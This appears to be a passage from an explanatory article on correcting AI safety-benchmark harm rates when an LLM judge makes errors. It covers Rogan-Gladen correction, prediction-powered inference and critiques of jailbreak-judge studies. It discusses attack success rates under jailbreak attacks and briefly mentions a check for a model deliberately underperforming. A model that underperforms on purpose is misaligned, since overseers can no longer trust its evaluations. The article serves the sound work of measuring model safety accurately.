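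OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, in which a model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attacks. This is a sensible standard for the model, but a safe model passes only if the grader also judges all n responses correctly. The 63% is to some extent a worst case, because judges often repeat the same mistake on similar responses. The false flags would then be concentrated on a few requests, and more of the others would have none.

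### Working back to the true rate

Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for p:

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For chatbot A, it gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, which equals the true rate of 2%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies any error in the numerator.

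In practice, testers have to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labeled. Suppose the judge passes 95 of 100 responses that people labeled harmless. Its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. At 0.98, A's corrected rate would be about 5%, and at 0.93 or less it would be negative. Estimating the corrected rate to within a percentage point would require about 2,500 labeled harmless responses. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first, then adding labels where they narrow the interval most. For a chatbot as safe as A, nearly all of the added labels should go to harmless responses, since there are too few harmful ones for the judge's misses to matter much.

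For one film catalog in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles this problem more carefully. Its judge decided whether pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge rated fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with resampled data to get an interval. The resampling is important because 3.2% is the judge's measured false-positive rate, which comes from only three mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1% to 9%.

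The correction also doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handled transactions, in which the judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. When r is zero, the formula returns zero or less for any useful judge.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes that a company that only needs a pass or fail can adjust the limit instead of correcting the score. If the company accepts a true harm rate of up to 3%, the corresponding limit on the share of responses the judge flags is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.03, or 7.55%. Chatbot A correctly passes with 6.7%, and B correctly fails with 8.4%. If the company applied the 3% limit to the raw scores, both would fail, and so would a chatbot that never said anything harmful. In practice, the limit would also need a margin for uncertainty in the error rates.

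The correction depends on using the right error rates for each chatbot. Suppose the judge's specificity is again 0.98 on B, but the testers measured it only on A and use 0.95 for both. The correction then lowers B's reported rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 0.6%. B appears 1.2 points safer than A before the correction and 1.4 points safer after it, although B actually gives harmful responses twice as often.

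Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. The judge, Mistral Large, marked answers to exam questions that had an answer key, so the true scores were known. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Gemma scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. When Fiedler corrected each model's score with the judge's error rates for that model, the estimated gap was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

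The judge was very poor at this task, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so most safety judges should cause smaller errors. But the math results suggest that a shared correction can mislead with better judges too. In math, the two values of J did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction produced a gap of 8.9 points between models whose true scores were 0.3 points apart. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore weak evidence that two models can share a correction.

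### Are safety judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judges' mistakes on several models under attack, where such differences are most likely. The researchers collected responses from four open models to 100 of HarmBench's 400 prompts, using plain requests and four kinds of attack. A fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge scored every response, and people then labeled 6,642 of those it had flagged. The researchers labeled 2,370 themselves and hired labelers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

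The researchers then compared the labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. On a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on one model's responses to plain requests and 58% of the time on another's. Changing the cut-off for flagging a response didn't help much. On one model's responses, JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. The researchers conclude that judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in such evaluations.

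The way the researchers chose responses for labeling explains much of this result. The sample contains only responses that the StrongREJECT judge flagged, so an exact copy of that judge would have flagged all of them. On a set that is half harmful, it would have been right exactly 50% of the time. The judge from the example above would also score 50% if tested this way, even though it is right about 95% of the time on chatbot A. The four judges are not copies of StrongREJECT, but the more of its mistakes they share, the closer to 50% they will score.

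The researchers had good reason to leave out the other responses. Most were refusals or irrelevant text, and labeling them would have used up the budget on cases that judges find easy. But this means the result covers only hard cases and can't show how accurate judges are overall.

Asking a second judge is unlikely to remove many false flags. Other judges could barely tell StrongREJECT's correct flags from its mistakes, and when three of the four judges were wrong about a response, the fourth was usually wrong too.

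The labels also measure compliance rather than real-world harm. Labelers rated responses from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful, which included partial answers full of caveats. Instructions that wouldn't work could still count if the model appeared to comply. A judge that looks for usable content would label some of these responses harmless and be marked wrong, so some of the measured "errors" are differences in definition.

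The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but these counts give 22% and 78%. Depending on which figures are right, most of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were either correct or wrong. The counts are more believable because the paper also notes that labels become rarer toward the harmful end of the scale. If the counts are right, only about 22% of the flags were correct. That figure depends on the mix of attacks, so it isn't StrongREJECT's precision in general.

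To correct attack success rates, the researchers multiply them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. The reversal is believable because that attack tries a request up to thousands of times, which gives the judge many chances to make a false positive. But precision accounts only for false positives. Multiplying r by precision gives Se·p, which counts the harmful responses the judge caught and leaves out the ones it missed. For chatbot A, the result would be 1.8%, close enough to the true rate of 2%. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it would be half the true rate. Nobody labeled the responses that StrongREJECT judged harmless, so the study cannot estimate how many of them were harmful.

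The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before counting an attack as successful. If 22% of flags are correct and mistakes are independent, the chance that the attack worked is 22% with one flag, 71% with five and 92% with ten. These figures are optimistic because a judge that wrongly flags one response to a request may well wrongly flag others for the same reason.

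Their other proposal is to keep only the 41 prompts on which judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a caption. They picked these prompts using the same labels that produced the 70%, so some of the gain would probably disappear with new responses. Dropping the other 59 prompts also changes what the benchmark measures. If judges struggle with subtle propaganda, a benchmark without it will have more accurate labels but won't detect a chatbot that writes it.

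### Using a few human labels to correct many judge labels

Selective labeling is also common in smaller checks. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a check in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and a researcher manually reviewed the ones it flagged. Such a review can catch false alarms but not cases the model missed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) used a sample of 240 responses that was biased in a different way, because it included extra cases on which automatic judges had disagreed. Two raters found 132 of the 240 clear enough to label as safe or harmful, and GPT-4o matched 103 of those labels. The paper warns that the proportions in this sample do not estimate attack success.

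If people label a random sample instead, testers can use it to correct the judge's rate on everything else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a general way to do this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The judge labels a large set of N responses, and both the judge and people label a separate random sample of n. The testers measure how far the judge's rate exceeds the human rate in the small sample and subtract that from its rate in the large set:

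estimate = judge's rate in large set − (judge's rate in sample − human rate in sample)

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(V(judge − human) / n + V(judge) / N)

V(judge − human) is the variance of the difference between the two labels. That difference is 1 for a false flag, −1 for a miss and 0 when the labels match. V(judge) is the variance of the judge's labels in the large set. The testers don't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity to use this method.

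Suppose the judge labels 20,000 of chatbot A's responses and flags 6.7% as harmful. People label another 1,000 and find 20 harmful ones, or 2.0%. The judge flags 18 of those 20 and 49 harmless responses, or 6.7% of the sample, which is 4.7 points too high. Subtracting this excess from the judge's rate on the 20,000 responses gives an estimate of 6.7 − 4.7 = 2.0%. The table compares this estimate with the alternatives.

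| Method | Estimate for A | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 6.7% | ±0.3 |
| Human labels alone | 2.0% | ±0.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.0% | ±1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | ±1.4 |
| Weighted version (PPI++) | 2.0% | ±0.8 |

The raw rate has the narrowest margin, but it is the only estimate that is wrong. The testers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge than by using either basic correction. The judge made 51 mistakes in a sample with only 20 harmful responses, and correcting for them adds more noise than the 20,000 extra labels remove. Angelopoulos and colleagues promise a narrower interval only when the predictions are good, and a judge has to be very good to meet that condition for rare harms. For an attack that succeeds 40% of the time, the same judge would cut the margin from 3.0 points to 1.8.

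PPI++ avoids the problem by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. It starts from the human rate and adds λ times the judge's rate in the large set minus its rate in the sample. The best λ here is about 0.25. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the unweighted method has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. It also shows that, for yes/no labels, the weighted version with the best λ is as precise as such an estimate can be. The proofs assume that the responses people label are chosen at random.

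Testers can narrow the interval further by using the judge to choose which responses people label, much as the DSM-5 researchers oversampled patients with rare disorders. For example, testers might have people label 300 randomly chosen responses that the judge flagged and 700 that it passed, then weight each group by its share of all responses. For chatbot A, the same number of labels, 1,000, would give a margin of about ±0.5 points. Unlike the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, these would cover some responses that the judge had passed. If people found nothing harmful among the 700, missed harms could still add as much as about 0.4 points to the true rate, but probably not more.

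The researchers disagree about whether testers can reuse labels from one chatbot for another. Suppose the 1,000 labels came from an older chatbot that gave harmful responses 10% of the time. The judge would overstate that chatbot's rate by 3.5 points, and prediction-powered inference would give A a rate of 3.2%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 2.0% because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But it is right only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both chatbots, and Fiedler found that judges may not. Collecting new labels for every chatbot is safer, but a benchmark that ranks 30 models would then need 30,000 labels.

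Better statistical methods can make the estimated failure rate a little more accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but allows only error rates that are plausible given the human labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for responses on which it was more or less confident reduced the average squared error by up to about 30%, which makes a typical error roughly a sixth smaller. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

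None of these methods corrects mistakes in the human labels themselves. If raters catch every harmful response from chatbot A but also mark 1% of the harmless ones harmful, they will report a "true" rate of about 3% instead of 2%. When harm is rare, the raters need high specificity too.

### What developers report and what they should publish

AI companies disclose that they use models to grade their safety tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 says that "LLM-based grading models" decide whether an answer breaks its policies. The GPT-6 Astra card warns readers not to compare its scores with those in older cards, because graders, policies and datasets change over time. The card's discussion of these scores doesn't give the graders' sensitivity or specificity.

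Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card gives a margin of error for each harmless response rate, some as small as 0.07 percentage points, but these margins can't account for a grader that makes the same kind of mistake on every run. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website, the grader counted only 0.47% of Fable 5.1's responses as harmful, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.5% of the harmless ones. However, this rate doesn't show how many harmful responses the grader missed. If it caught only half of them, the true rate of harmful responses could be 0.94%.

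In one of the hacking tests in the same card, the model being tested also judges whether each of its successful attacks used the intended vulnerability. Anthropic says it validated this check against cases that experts had reviewed, but each model in the comparison still has a different judge, and those judges may have different error rates.

Even when developers publish a judge's accuracy, readers may not be able to use it to correct a harm rate. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* counts its safety classifier as correct on a text only if it matches the reference labels for every policy at once. This test is demanding, but a single accuracy figure doesn't separate false flags from misses, and the correction requires both rates.

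*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 as its judge, which agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, with a kappa of 0.90. All five mistakes were false flags, meaning harmless responses judged harmful. These figures imply that about half the responses were harmful and that the judge's specificity was about 0.9. Despite the high kappa, a harmless model would appear to give harmful responses about 10% of the time at that specificity. The paper argues that its results understate how well defenses work because the judge overcounts successful attacks. That follows only if the false flags fall mainly on the defended models, since false flags on the undefended ones make the defenses look better than they are.

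In a checklist for such evaluations, Fiedler asks researchers to report whether and how they corrected a score, which models produced the responses that people labeled, what kinds of uncertainty the interval covers, and how often the judge was right on harmful and harmless responses from each model. If the judge does badly, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a more favorable correction. A safety benchmark should also report how many people labeled each response, how well they agreed after correction for chance, and whether they saw the judge's verdict first. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed labelers the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labels toward the judge's answer.

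The table below summarizes this with invented figures for chatbots A and B. The judge's specificity is 0.95 on A and 0.98 on B.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw harm rate, 20,000 responses | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Responses labeled by people, chosen at random | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Raters per response, without seeing the judge's verdict | 3 | 3 |
| Krippendorff's alpha among raters | 0.62 | 0.58 |
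| Harmful responses the judge caught | 18 of 20 | 36 of 40 |
| Harmless responses the judge flagged | 49 of 980 | 19 of 960 |
| Corrected harm rate, PPI++ (95% interval) | 2.0% (1.2 to 2.8) | 4.0% (3.2 to 4.8) |

A reader who saw only the first row would choose B. B's corrected rate is about 2 points higher than A's, with a 95% interval for the difference of roughly 0.9 to 3.1 points.
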